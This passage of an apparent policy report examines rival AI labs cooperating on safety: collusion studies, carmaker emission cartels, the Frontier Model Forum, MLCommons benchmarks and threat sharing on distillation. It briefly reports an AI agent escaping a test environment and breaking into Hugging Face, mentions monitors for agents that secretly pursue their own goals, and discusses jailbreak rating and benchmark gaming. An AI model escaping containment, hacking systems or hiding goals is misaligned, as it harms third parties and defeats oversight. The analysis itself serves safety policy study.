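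In April 1999 ten drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, formed the SNP Consortium to find single-letter differences in human DNA, known as SNPs. Wellcome gave $14 million of the budget of about $45 million, and the companies gave the rest, about $3 million each. The consortium paid academic laboratories to find SNPs and put the results in a public database, with no early access for members. It filed patent applications only to establish a date of discovery, so that nobody else could patent the same SNPs later. The target was 300,000 SNPs in two years. By February 2001 the consortium and the publicly funded Human Genome Project had published a map of 1.42 million.

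The companies sold drugs, not SNPs, so they lost little by giving the map away. Members paid $3 million each, a small enough sum that they accepted other drug companies using the map for free. Firms that had hoped to sell the data lost out. It is hard to tell how much the map sped up the search for new drugs, because there is no obvious comparison group.

A public benchmark is probably the closest equivalent in AI safety, since all the labs need good tests and none depends on selling them for revenue.

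### Do research ventures help companies collude?

Companies that meet to discuss research can end up discussing prices. Even without an explicit agreement on prices, each company can withdraw its cooperation on a joint project from a partner that undercuts it. Shared production methods also bring the partners' costs closer together, which makes it easier for them to settle on a price.

Economists can't observe secret agreements, so they look for indirect evidence. Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, used market shares. If a joint research venture makes its members more efficient, they should sell more and take business from outsiders. If the members collude, they sell less to push up the price, and outsiders pick up some of the lost sales. A fall in members' market share therefore suggests that they are colluding, and that collusion lowers their share by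 more than any gain in efficiency raises it.

They applied this test to ventures that companies registered between 1985 and 1999 under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which gives such ventures milder antitrust treatment. Large companies often belonged to many at once. Exxon and Texaco, for example, were each in more than 70. Duso and colleagues therefore counted how many of its direct rivals a company met across all its ventures, and estimated the effect on its market share over three years:

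| Whom the company met in its ventures | Change in market share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Anyone (all ventures) | +0.2, not significant |
| No direct rivals | +3.4 |
| At least one direct rival | −0.2, not significant |
| Few rivals (2 percent of them on average) | +0.4, not significant |
| More rivals (9 percent on average) | −0.9, weakly significant |
| Many rivals (39 percent on average) | −2.8 |

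Companies in the last group had an average market share of 16 percent, so a loss of 2.8 points is substantial. An innocent explanation, that large networks are slow and full of free riders, is unlikely because companies with medium-sized or large networks of non-rivals gained market share.

Duso and colleagues estimate that collusion becomes likely once a company's network covers more than about 18 percent of its direct rivals. A lab with five direct rivals would pass that point by working with one of them. However, the figure is weak evidence about AI, because it comes from industries that typically had dozens of firms and is significant only at the 10 percent level. The test also relies on outsiders gaining market share, so it could not detect collusion if every frontier lab joined the same consortium.

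Goeree and Helland's *Do research joint ventures serve a collusive function?* instead examined what companies did when collusion became riskier. Michelle Goeree published the final version in 2022 under the same title and the surname Sovinsky, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

In 1993 the US Department of Justice gave companies a much stronger incentive to confess to a cartel. The first company to come forward before an investigation began would automatically escape prosecution, along with its executives. Applications for leniency rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Colluding became riskier because any partner might confess first, but joint research was worth as much as before. If companies joined research ventures only for the research, the new policy should not have affected their decision to join.

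Sovinsky estimates that it reduced the average probability of joining a venture by 41 percent among computer and chip makers, 34 percent among telecommunications firms and 33 percent among oil refiners. Other things also changed in the 1990s, but one of them, the 1993 extension of the 1984 law to joint production, should have encouraged ventures. The study covers three industries with a history of antitrust suits, so its figures probably overstate the problem elsewhere. Some honest companies may also have decided that meeting their rivals was no longer worth the legal risk.

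In one of Sovinsky's examples, Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida paid more than $732 million in fines for fixing the price of memory chips, while Micron avoided criminal fines by seeking amnesty. Companies in the case had belonged to research ventures, including SEMATECH. Membership gave them opportunities to talk, but it doesn't show that they fixed prices at research meetings.

The two studies have different weaknesses but reach similar conclusions, so some ventures between close rivals probably did restrain competition, though it is unclear how many. The 2010 version of the market-share study found that rivals' average loss of share after joining a venture was too small to distinguish from chance, but according to Sovinsky, the 2014 version found that they did lose share on average.

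### When carmakers held clean technology back

Those studies are about prices and sales. A worse possibility for AI is that rivals agree to hold back safety. Competition authorities have twice accused carmakers of doing something similar with pollution controls.

In the 1960s cars caused about 60 percent of US air pollution, according to Time magazine. The federal government had encouraged carmakers to work on the problem together, and in 1955 they had agreed to license their pollution-control patents to one another. This pre-competitive sharing meant that any good device could spread to every make of car, but it also gave each company little reason to hurry, because inventing a better device would gain it little over its rivals.

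In January 1969 the Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging, according to The Pop History Dig, that they had conspired since 1953 to prevent and delay the use of pollution controls. The court's opinion, reproduced on vLex, describes an alleged agreement not to compete in researching, developing, making or installing the equipment, or in buying patents on it from others.

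The companies settled after eight months of negotiation, and the court entered its judgment on October 29, 1969. They admitted nothing and paid no fine. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), the settlement barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards. The second prohibition matters for AI because labs that share research through a consortium can easily use it to agree on what to tell governments.

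No court decided whether the carmakers had delayed anything. Twenty-two states and many others brought their own suits, which an appeals court dismissed in 1976 (Environmental Law Reporter, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, 1976). In an earlier ruling in that litigation, the judge noted that the plaintiffs had conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue (Hall Approved, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*). The case therefore shows what the government feared from joint research, but it is weak evidence of how much cleaner cars would have been without that research.

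The European case is stronger because the companies acknowledged their part in it. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which a car can remove by spraying a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better, but the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about this system, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*.

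Between 2009 and 2014 the carmakers agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks, the distance a car should cover between refills, and an estimate of how much AdBlue an average car would use. None of them then had to worry that a rival would fit a bigger tank and sell a cleaner car. The cartel could do harm even within the emission limits. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said the companies had the technology to clean better than the law required but avoided competing to do so. In a statement reprinted in Sharing4Good's *Antitrust*, she described the case as being about "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong".

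In July 2021 the European Commission fined the companies €875 million. Volkswagen had to pay close to €500 million and BMW close to €375 million, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). Daimler escaped a fine of around €727 million because it had revealed the cartel, according to the blog Competition Intelligence (2021). Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021) points out that the Commission had never before fined companies solely for colluding to restrict a technical development. The law firm Kramer Levin notes that the Commission cut all the fines by 20 percent.

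The Commission condemned only some of what the carmakers did together. According to Reed Smith (2021), another law firm, it did not condemn a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks, talks on quality standards for the liquid or joint development of software to control the dose. Engineers could discuss the filler neck and the tank in the same afternoon, since both are parts of one system. But a standard filler neck lets any driver refill at any pump, while an agreed tank size limits how clean the car can be.

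### Which conditions hold in AI

Frontier labs easily meet the condition that mattered most in Japan, because they build similar models by similar methods and what one lab learns about a failure is often useful to the others. Some safety research, such as work on why models behave differently when they are being tested, is also basic enough to resemble the more successful Japanese projects. A training method that will go into the next release is much closer to the product, and the Japanese evidence is less encouraging for that kind of work.

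Frontier AI labs don't meet the condition that research partners should sell different products. Japanese officials could often choose companies that weren't direct rivals, and SEMATECH could work with its members' suppliers. A consortium of frontier labs consists of direct competitors, and there are so few of them that even a small project includes much of the market. Both collusion studies give reason to worry about such groups.

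AI labs can publish only some of their safety research. The SNP Consortium published everything, which protected outsiders because members had nothing to withhold from them. Labs can publish most benchmarks too, but they can't safely publish a working method for getting a model to help design a pathogen. The most dangerous findings therefore have to stay within a small group, and outsiders have to trust that the group is sharing warnings and not business plans.

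Each company must remain free to do better than the others, a condition the European carmakers failed to meet but AI labs can meet whatever their market looks like. SEMATECH's members could do as much extra research as they liked, but the carmakers agreed on how much exhaust cleaning would be enough. Labs would be doing the equivalent of agreeing on tank size if they reached an understanding about how many weeks to test a model before release and treated it as a ceiling. They can share the tests themselves without any such understanding.

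Nitrogen oxides from cars mostly harm people other than the driver, and a driver can't see whether the exhaust is a little cleaner than the law requires, so cleaner exhaust wins a carmaker few customers. Work on catastrophic AI risks also wins a lab few customers. If labs quietly agreed to do less of it, customers might not notice, and the labs would lose few of them.

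## Which bodies do shared safety work in AI?

Rival AI companies work together on safety in at least eight bodies. All are voluntary, and none can order a member to change a model or delay its release.

| Body | Started | Who takes part | Main shared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | Companies, universities, charities and media organisations | Guidance on responsible practice |
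| MLCommons | 2020 | Companies of all sizes and academics | Benchmarks, including one for safety |
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Six of the largest US developers | Common methods, threat information, research grants |
| AI Alliance | 2023 | IBM, Meta and others that favour open AI | Open models and tools |
| US AI Safety Institute Consortium | 2024 | Companies, universities and others, convened by the US government | Guidelines and tests |
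| Coalition for Secure AI | 2024 | AI, cloud and security companies | Protecting AI systems from attack |
| Alignment Project | 2025 | A UK government institute, other governments and AI companies | Research grants |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | 2026 | NVIDIA and more than 35 other founders | Open security tools |

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and these six were still the only members in August 2026, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The Forum is a US non-profit that is funded by its members' fees and does not lobby, according to its *Our mission*. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, reports to a board of representatives from the member companies. The board oversees the Forum's technical work, but four of the six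 board members named in the *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) held policy or public-affairs posts rather than technical ones.

To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The founders originally defined these as models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, according to a copy of their announcement on Longterm Wiki. Taken literally, that definition would admit only the leading company. The Forum now counts any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company a few months behind the leaders can qualify.

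An applicant also needs a record of safety work. According to its *Membership* page, the Frontier Model Forum asks applicants to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, publish their guidelines for assessing those risks, support outside research, and show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. They must also promise to take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years. These conditions require a company to have safety procedures but don't set a level of risk at which it has to stop.

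The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. By comparison, SEMATECH spent about $200 million a year in the 1980s. The Forum's revenue pays for a secretariat but not a laboratory, and it mostly produces documents that specialists from its member companies write together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports published by the end of July 2026.

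Four workstreams produce these documents. Two deal with the misuse of AI, one in biology and the other in cyberattacks. The third covers protecting the models themselves from thieves and spies. The fourth covers frontier AI frameworks, which are companies' written plans for handling the most severe risks. In such a plan, a developer names the risks, sets capability thresholds, explains how it will test whether a model has reached one, and lists the safeguards it will add if one has. For example, it might require stronger safeguards for any model that gives a novice real help in making a pathogen.

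The biology workstream has gone furthest towards common rules. It began in December 2024 with a classification of safety tests. In March 2025 it proposed sorting test results into those developers should publish, disclose only to trusted experts, or keep private. In May 2025 it described an emerging industry consensus on the threshold at which a model's biological abilities call for more testing or stronger safeguards. Unlike a classification, a shared threshold affects when each company starts spending money on protection. The Forum's threshold is guidance, and members may set a stricter one.

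In 2026 the Forum took up newer subjects, such as the security of AI agents and whether developers can keep monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Members also exchange warnings under an agreement they signed in March 2025.

The Forum's most concrete product so far is a scale for rating jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the episode showed that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks, and that it was working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their draft scored a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easy it is to discover.

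The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers only cyberattacks, uses almost the same four categories. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported its release on November 10, 2026 and likened it to the scale that security teams use to rank software flaws. A jailbreak that gets a model to repeat a textbook explanation of a known flaw would rate low, while one that anybody can paste into a chat window to get working attack code would rate high, and a lab should fix it first.

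The scale is still unproven. The Forum has yet to establish that different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until December 21, 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Executives from five of the six members, all except Meta, endorsed the scale in that announcement.

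### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's founders also pay for research by outsiders. In October 2023 they set up the AI Safety Fund with four philanthropic donors: Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The Forum gives the fund's size as $12 million in its annual report and as more than $10 million on its *AI Safety Fund* page.

In its first round, the AI Safety Fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biological safety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI. In the second, it gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals. They include Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, which is measuring how much agents that can operate a computer add to the risk of cyberattacks. The full list is in the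 Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

The best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test by SecureBio, a biosecurity group. It has 322 questions about problems in laboratory work on viruses, many with original photographs and microscope images. A model that answers them well could help someone whose experiment keeps failing, and a would-be attacker can't easily get that help from a textbook. SecureBio makes the questions available to company safety teams, regulators and academics. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. When the annual report came out, Nemesys was withholding them until reviewers had checked whether publishing them would be dangerous.

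The fund has been slow by the standards of the field. It asked for second-round proposals in late 2024 and made the awards in November 2025. In between, the Meridian Institute, the non-profit that ran the fund, announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. At most about $3 million of the original $12 million can be left after two rounds, and the Forum plans to spend it on narrowly defined projects.

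### MLCommons and its safety benchmark

A shared test is useful to customers only if no company can skew it in its own favour. MLCommons, a non-profit that grew out of a project to measure how fast computers run AI, has tried to build such a test for chatbots. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. A working group open to anyone made the design decisions by consensus, and MLCommons's governing board balances academia with small and large companies. The paper's authors include staff of Google, Meta and NVIDIA, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic.

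AILuminate sends a chatbot 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, such as violent crime, self-harm, privacy and weapons of mass destruction. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, while others imitate a user who knows a little about safeguards and offers an excuse, such as being a safety researcher. Several AI models then judge whether each answer breaks the benchmark's written rules. MLCommons uses several models because a single one might favour its own developer's chatbot. People also check a small sample of the judgements.

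The grade depends on the share of answers that break the rules, compared with the share for a reference system. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and are relatively open for anyone to download. It uses the worse of their two scores. If the reference broke the rules in 4 percent of its answers, the grades would be:

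| Grade | Rule | Share of answers that break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1 percent, whatever the reference | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference | Up to 2% |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference | 2% to 6% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference | 6% to 12% |
| Poor | At least three times the reference | 12% or more |

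A frontier lab can therefore earn a "Good" by roughly matching the safety of a much smaller model. The standard for "Good" rises as small open models get safer, which keeps some pressure on all developers, but it would fall if those models became less safe. Only "Excellent" is a fixed target, and no system had reached it when Ghosh and colleagues wrote.

MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret because a developer that had them could train its model to pass. It gives developers a separate practice set of 12,000 prompts and has published a tenth of those. It also conceals which models make up the jury and how it combines their votes, since a company could otherwise use the same jury to filter its chatbot's answers and get a perfect score even if the chatbot wasn't perfectly safe. This secrecy means outsiders have to trust MLCommons.

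Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the benchmark. The jury makes enough mistakes that a chatbot's true result could fall in more than one grade. Each test is a single question and answer, so it misses harm that builds up over a long conversation. The benchmark also leaves out expert attackers, who would succeed much more often. In a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval, automated refinement raised the success rate of harmful prompts from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model did worse against jailbreaks. MLCommons has since drafted a separate jailbreak benchmark.

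Benchmarks also become less useful as developers learn what is in them. MLCommons (2026) cites BenchRisk, a scheme for assessing benchmarks, which gave AILuminate 75 out of 100 for longevity and the median benchmark 5. BenchRisk is not as independent as MLCommons says. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the paper that introduced BenchRisk, an earlier version of MLCommons' own benchmark inspired the scheme, and the list of possible failures started with problems that the benchmark's developers had found and tried to fix. AILuminate was therefore likely to score well.

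MLCommons plans to replace prompts that no longer distinguish good models from bad ones. Contractors wrote the first set. Under the new plan, MLCommons staff, members of the public, hired specialists and volunteers from member organisations can write prompts too, and some of those organisations make the models under test. MLCommons intends to check that every contributor is qualified and record who wrote each prompt, which should at least make it possible to see whether a company's own prompts are suspiciously easy for its model.

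MLCommons is also turning the benchmark into something buyers can use. In February 2026 it announced a programme, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, that will test models for developers before release and condense the results into a risk label (MLCommons, 2026). The test is voluntary, but if banks and hospitals start asking for the label, a developer without one will lose sales, and the benchmark will influence developers more than anything the Forum has written.

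### Wider coalitions

The Partnership on AI is the oldest of these bodies. Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and its members include charities, universities and media organisations as well as companies. In October 2023 it published guidance on releasing large AI models safely. Its varied membership makes it better suited to debating how companies should behave than to handling confidential details of an attack.

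IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 founding members. It promotes open AI, in which developers let others download, inspect and adapt their models. Safety is one part of its programme.

The Coalition for Secure AI has the narrower purpose of protecting AI applications from attackers. It started in July 2024 under OASIS, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, and its founders included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, NVIDIA and Cohere, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024). Companies that otherwise disagree can work together on security because they all lose when customers think AI products are easy to hack. The coalition has since joined MOSAIC, a group of several organisations trying to make their AI security guidance consistent. An executive at the SANS Institute, a security training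 organisation that is also a member, explained that students who asked which guidance to follow were getting different answers from different sources.

NVIDIA and more than 35 partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 2026. Earlier that month, an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack with the help of an open Chinese model, and the alliance's founders cited this as evidence that defenders need open tools, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The first contribution to the alliance was NVIDIA's NOOA, free software that makes AI agents easier to test and audit, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026).

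Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Palantir and SpaceX joined the alliance, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*. The split follows business interests fairly closely. The three absent labs earn money by selling access to closed models, whereas NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, so it gains if open models spread. Both groups may be sincere about safety, but each has joined a body whose idea of safety suits its own business. Microsoft belongs to both the alliance and the Forum.

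### Coalitions that governments convene

In February 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought together more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations in a consortium to support its new AI Safety Institute. The Frontier Model Forum was a founding member. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

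Much of CAISI's most visible work in 2026 has been with one lab at a time. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 during a two-week limited release and took part in talks with Anthropic about lifting the export controls. A lab working with CAISI this way shows an unreleased model to officials rather than competitors, which avoids much of the antitrust problem, but rivals learn less from one another. CAISI has had trouble keeping a leader. Its director, Chris Fall, left in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily, according to Lau and colleagues.

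That month the White House also announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse led by the Treasury Department. It is meant to help AI companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure find and fix software flaws that advanced models discover.

The UK has put its effort into research grants through the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems do what people intend. In its first round, the project awarded £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI committed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes also contributed (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research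 Teams*). The institute planned to open a second round in summer 2026.

At the exchange rate in Cummings's figures, that round was worth about $36 million, nearly four times as much as both rounds of the AI Safety Fund combined. Public money makes sense here because labs have little incentive to prevent harm to outsiders, even when they share the cost. A common fund run by a government also gives rival labs fewer chances to discuss their research plans than a joint laboratory would.

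### Who is missing

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the most notable company missing from the Frontier Model Forum. It builds general-purpose models that compete with the members' and has published a risk framework, so the Forum's conditions don't obviously exclude it. Its parent company did join the Open Secure AI Alliance.

No start-ups or smaller companies belong to the Forum either, according to a Just Security article. The article supports the CATS Act, a bill that would give smaller developers legal cover to cooperate on security, and the gap helps its case, but the membership list confirms this. A small company may struggle to build a competitive frontier model, document its safety reviews and commit to three years of funding. If it stays out of the Forum, it may learn about a new jailbreak later than its larger rivals.

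Chinese labs are absent from the Forum and from most other Western bodies. The political obstacles are large, and some of the Forum's work is directed against Chinese companies. In February 2026 it published a brief on adversarial distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of another company's model to copy its abilities without permission. US labs accuse several Chinese labs of doing this on an industrial scale.

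Chinese researchers nevertheless study many of the same dangers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, covers deception, self-replication, collusion between AI systems and AI research that escapes human control. It cites earlier work by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese and Western labs can therefore still learn from each other's published research, but they have no comparable way to share private warnings. This gap is serious because anyone can download the best Chinese models, so a flaw in their safeguards could cause harm in any country.

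### Does membership change what companies do?

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have published a frontier AI framework, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, and half of them (Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA) are outside the Forum. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

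Amazon and Meta joined the Forum later than the others, on May 20, 2024, and published their frameworks after that. This sequence doesn't show that membership led them to publish, because the day after joining they were among 16 companies that promised governments at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. xAI made the same promise and also kept it. Government pressure therefore explains all three companies' frameworks, while Forum membership explains at most Amazon's and Meta's.

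The law also complicates later comparisons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks that summer as US and European compliance deadlines approached. The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, judged that the frameworks of members and xAI alike "have weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decision.

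*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models, and the five Forum members finished in the middle. The average was 40 out of 100, with leaders at around 75, a middle group at around 35 and the weakest at around 15, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Companies that sell mainly to businesses and those that release open models tended to score above average. According to the index, large companies finish in the middle because they want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one, an explanation unrelated to the Forum.

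None of this proves that membership has no effect. The Forum admits only companies that already have safety procedures, so even a large difference between members and outsiders might have existed before anyone joined. Whether one lab fixed a flaw sooner because another lab warned it also can't be determined from public documents. The jailbreak scale should allow a better test, because it is new and easy to recognise. If members start publishing ratings and fixing the worst jailbreaks first, while comparable companies outside the Forum do not, that would be the first good evidence that membership changes what a lab does.

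## What do rival labs share, and what do they hold back?

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to warn each other about attacks on their models and dangerous things the models can do. The Forum had spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the companies' lawyers and technical experts, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is voluntary, so a lab that finds a problem can still keep it to itself.

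### How the 2025 agreement works

The agreement covers three categories of information. The first two columns below follow the Forum's description, and the third lists what a competitor could infer from a report.

| Category | Examples | What else a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, or training data that someone has tampered with | How weak the lab's safeguards are |
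| Threats | Signs of who is trying to break into a model, and how | Little, unless the attacker is also a customer |
| Capabilities of concern | An ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously | How advanced the lab's models are |

The clearest public description of how a report passes between companies concerns some early briefings. After Anthropic published several ways to jailbreak models and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its products, the Frontier Model Forum helped notify their researchers' counterparts at the other companies. This way, the warning reaches people who can check their own models for the same flaw, without first passing through several layers of management.

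The Forum has since built a confidential system for these exchanges, with legal rules meant to protect trade secrets and avoid antitrust violations. In its public accounts of the system, the Forum doesn't explain whether recipients learn which lab sent a report. The sender's identity matters most in reports about dangerous capabilities, because a warning can prompt rivals to speed up if they know who sent it, as in Ding's model.

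Members may use what they receive only for purposes on a fixed list. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) sets out nine. A company may use a report to:

- detect threats
- monitor its systems for misuse
- strengthen its safeguards
- look for weaknesses in its own systems
- test its models
- train them to close known safety gaps
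- prepare for incidents
- do safety research
- write internal safety policies

Most of the entries repeat that the use must be for safety or security.

These limits are easy to apply to a list of suspicious network addresses but hard to apply to an idea. Suppose one lab reports that its model gradually forgets its instructions in long conversations, and that attackers exploit this. A second lab generates thousands of long artificial conversations and uses them to train its own model to keep following instructions. The limits allow this because it closes a known safety gap. But the training also makes the second lab's model a better office assistant, and nobody can separate the safety improvement from the improvement customers will pay for.

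Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to its *Progress Update* (February 2026). They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test questions for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a legitimate user or an attacker. For instance, a student might ask how a virus infects cells, but so might somebody trying to make it more infectious. Some of this material is too dangerous to publish, so rivals could only have worked on it together through a private channel.

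In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum reported that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither that brief nor the February update gives the number of reports, the time members took to act on them, or an example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had warned it. The claim is plausible, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, but outsiders can't tell whether members share information daily or a few times a year. Even a count of reports in each category would show whether labs report dangerous capabilities at all or mostly stick to jailbreaks, which are less risky for them to reveal.

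The Forum keeps this voluntary channel separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally tells a government body about an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law requires it. The Forum warns in its brief that companies will share less if using the channel can trigger a duty to report. That concern is reasonable, but it also means the channel works best when regulators and the public see little of what passes through it. People who want more outside scrutiny of the labs have reason to object to this.

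### Distillation, where safety and revenue coincide

Distillation is a harder case. A developer tries to copy a closed model by sending it a very large number of prompts and training on the answers, often after gaining access by deception. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported in April 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three labs were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts.

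Labs can detect copying better together because each sees only its own traffic. A copier that spreads its prompts over three labs and hundreds of accounts may look like an ordinary customer to each of them. According to Just Security, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thinks US companies could usefully compare clues such as details of suspicious accounts, where their traffic comes from, how they behave, and "hashed" prompts. A hash is a kind of fingerprint of a text, so two labs can compare hashes to find out that they received the same prompt without showing each other what their customers wrote.

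In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director made the security argument to a House subcommittee on June 4. Distillation copies a model's abilities but not the safeguards around it. A foreign government can therefore use it to speed up its own AI programme and then attack American infrastructure with the resulting model. If the copier releases its model for anyone to download, criminals get those abilities too, and no company can cut them off.

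The same copying costs the labs money. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* explains that a distilled model can do much of what the original does at a lower price. According to the transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026), Andy Ogles, who chaired the June hearing, said that Chinese models anyone can download were good enough for most of what an ordinary business needs and ran at a fraction of the cost. As such models improve, more customers have a reason to stop paying OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

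Meserole told the subcommittee that foreign models used to take 12 to 18 months to match leading American ones and now take about four to six, and that this was probably connected with the growth of distillation. The connection is likely, but the figures alone don't establish it, because Chinese labs also do their own research. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model when it built Kimi K3.

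Stopping distillation would also leave some of the danger in place. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, said at the same hearing that criminals had already used AI, though not the newest models, to write an attack on a previously unknown software flaw.

Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, recommended measures such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies watch for misuse, which help against other threats as well as distillation. This criterion helps separate the two motives. A shared list of accounts that pose as ordinary customers helps labs catch hackers as well as copiers, whereas an agreement to make copying more expensive for everyone might mainly protect the labs' prices. Toner also warned that labs must not use worries about intellectual property as an excuse for not telling governments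 and the public about risks.

The labs have done less together on distillation than the news in April suggested. Meserole told Congress at the June hearing that antitrust law had forced the Forum to be cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation. Meserole also said, "We have not had a conversation about how to counter it." The April news and this testimony can both be true, because labs can compare signs of an attack without deciding together what to do about it.

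Labs can easily move from sharing warnings to agreeing on a response. When one lab tells another that an account looks suspicious, each can still decide for itself whether to close it, but if they agree that all of them will close it, they are deciding together whom to sell to. Just Security describes a bigger step, an agreement to delay the wide release of new models. A lab might release a new model only to trusted customers at first, so that copiers have to wait. But that achieves little if a rival releases a similar model to everybody the same week, since a copier needs only one good model to learn from. The delay would work only if the labs agreed on it, and such an agreement could look like an output restriction, a deal among rivals to release less than they otherwise would.

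### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released. They published the results at the same time in late August. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. Two of these, o3 and o4-mini, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The other two, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, answer directly.

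Both labs relaxed some of the safeguards that sit outside the model, such as filters that would have blocked the test prompts. The results therefore describe how the models themselves behave and not what a customer of either company would have met. OpenAI's tests fell into four groups:

| Subject | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
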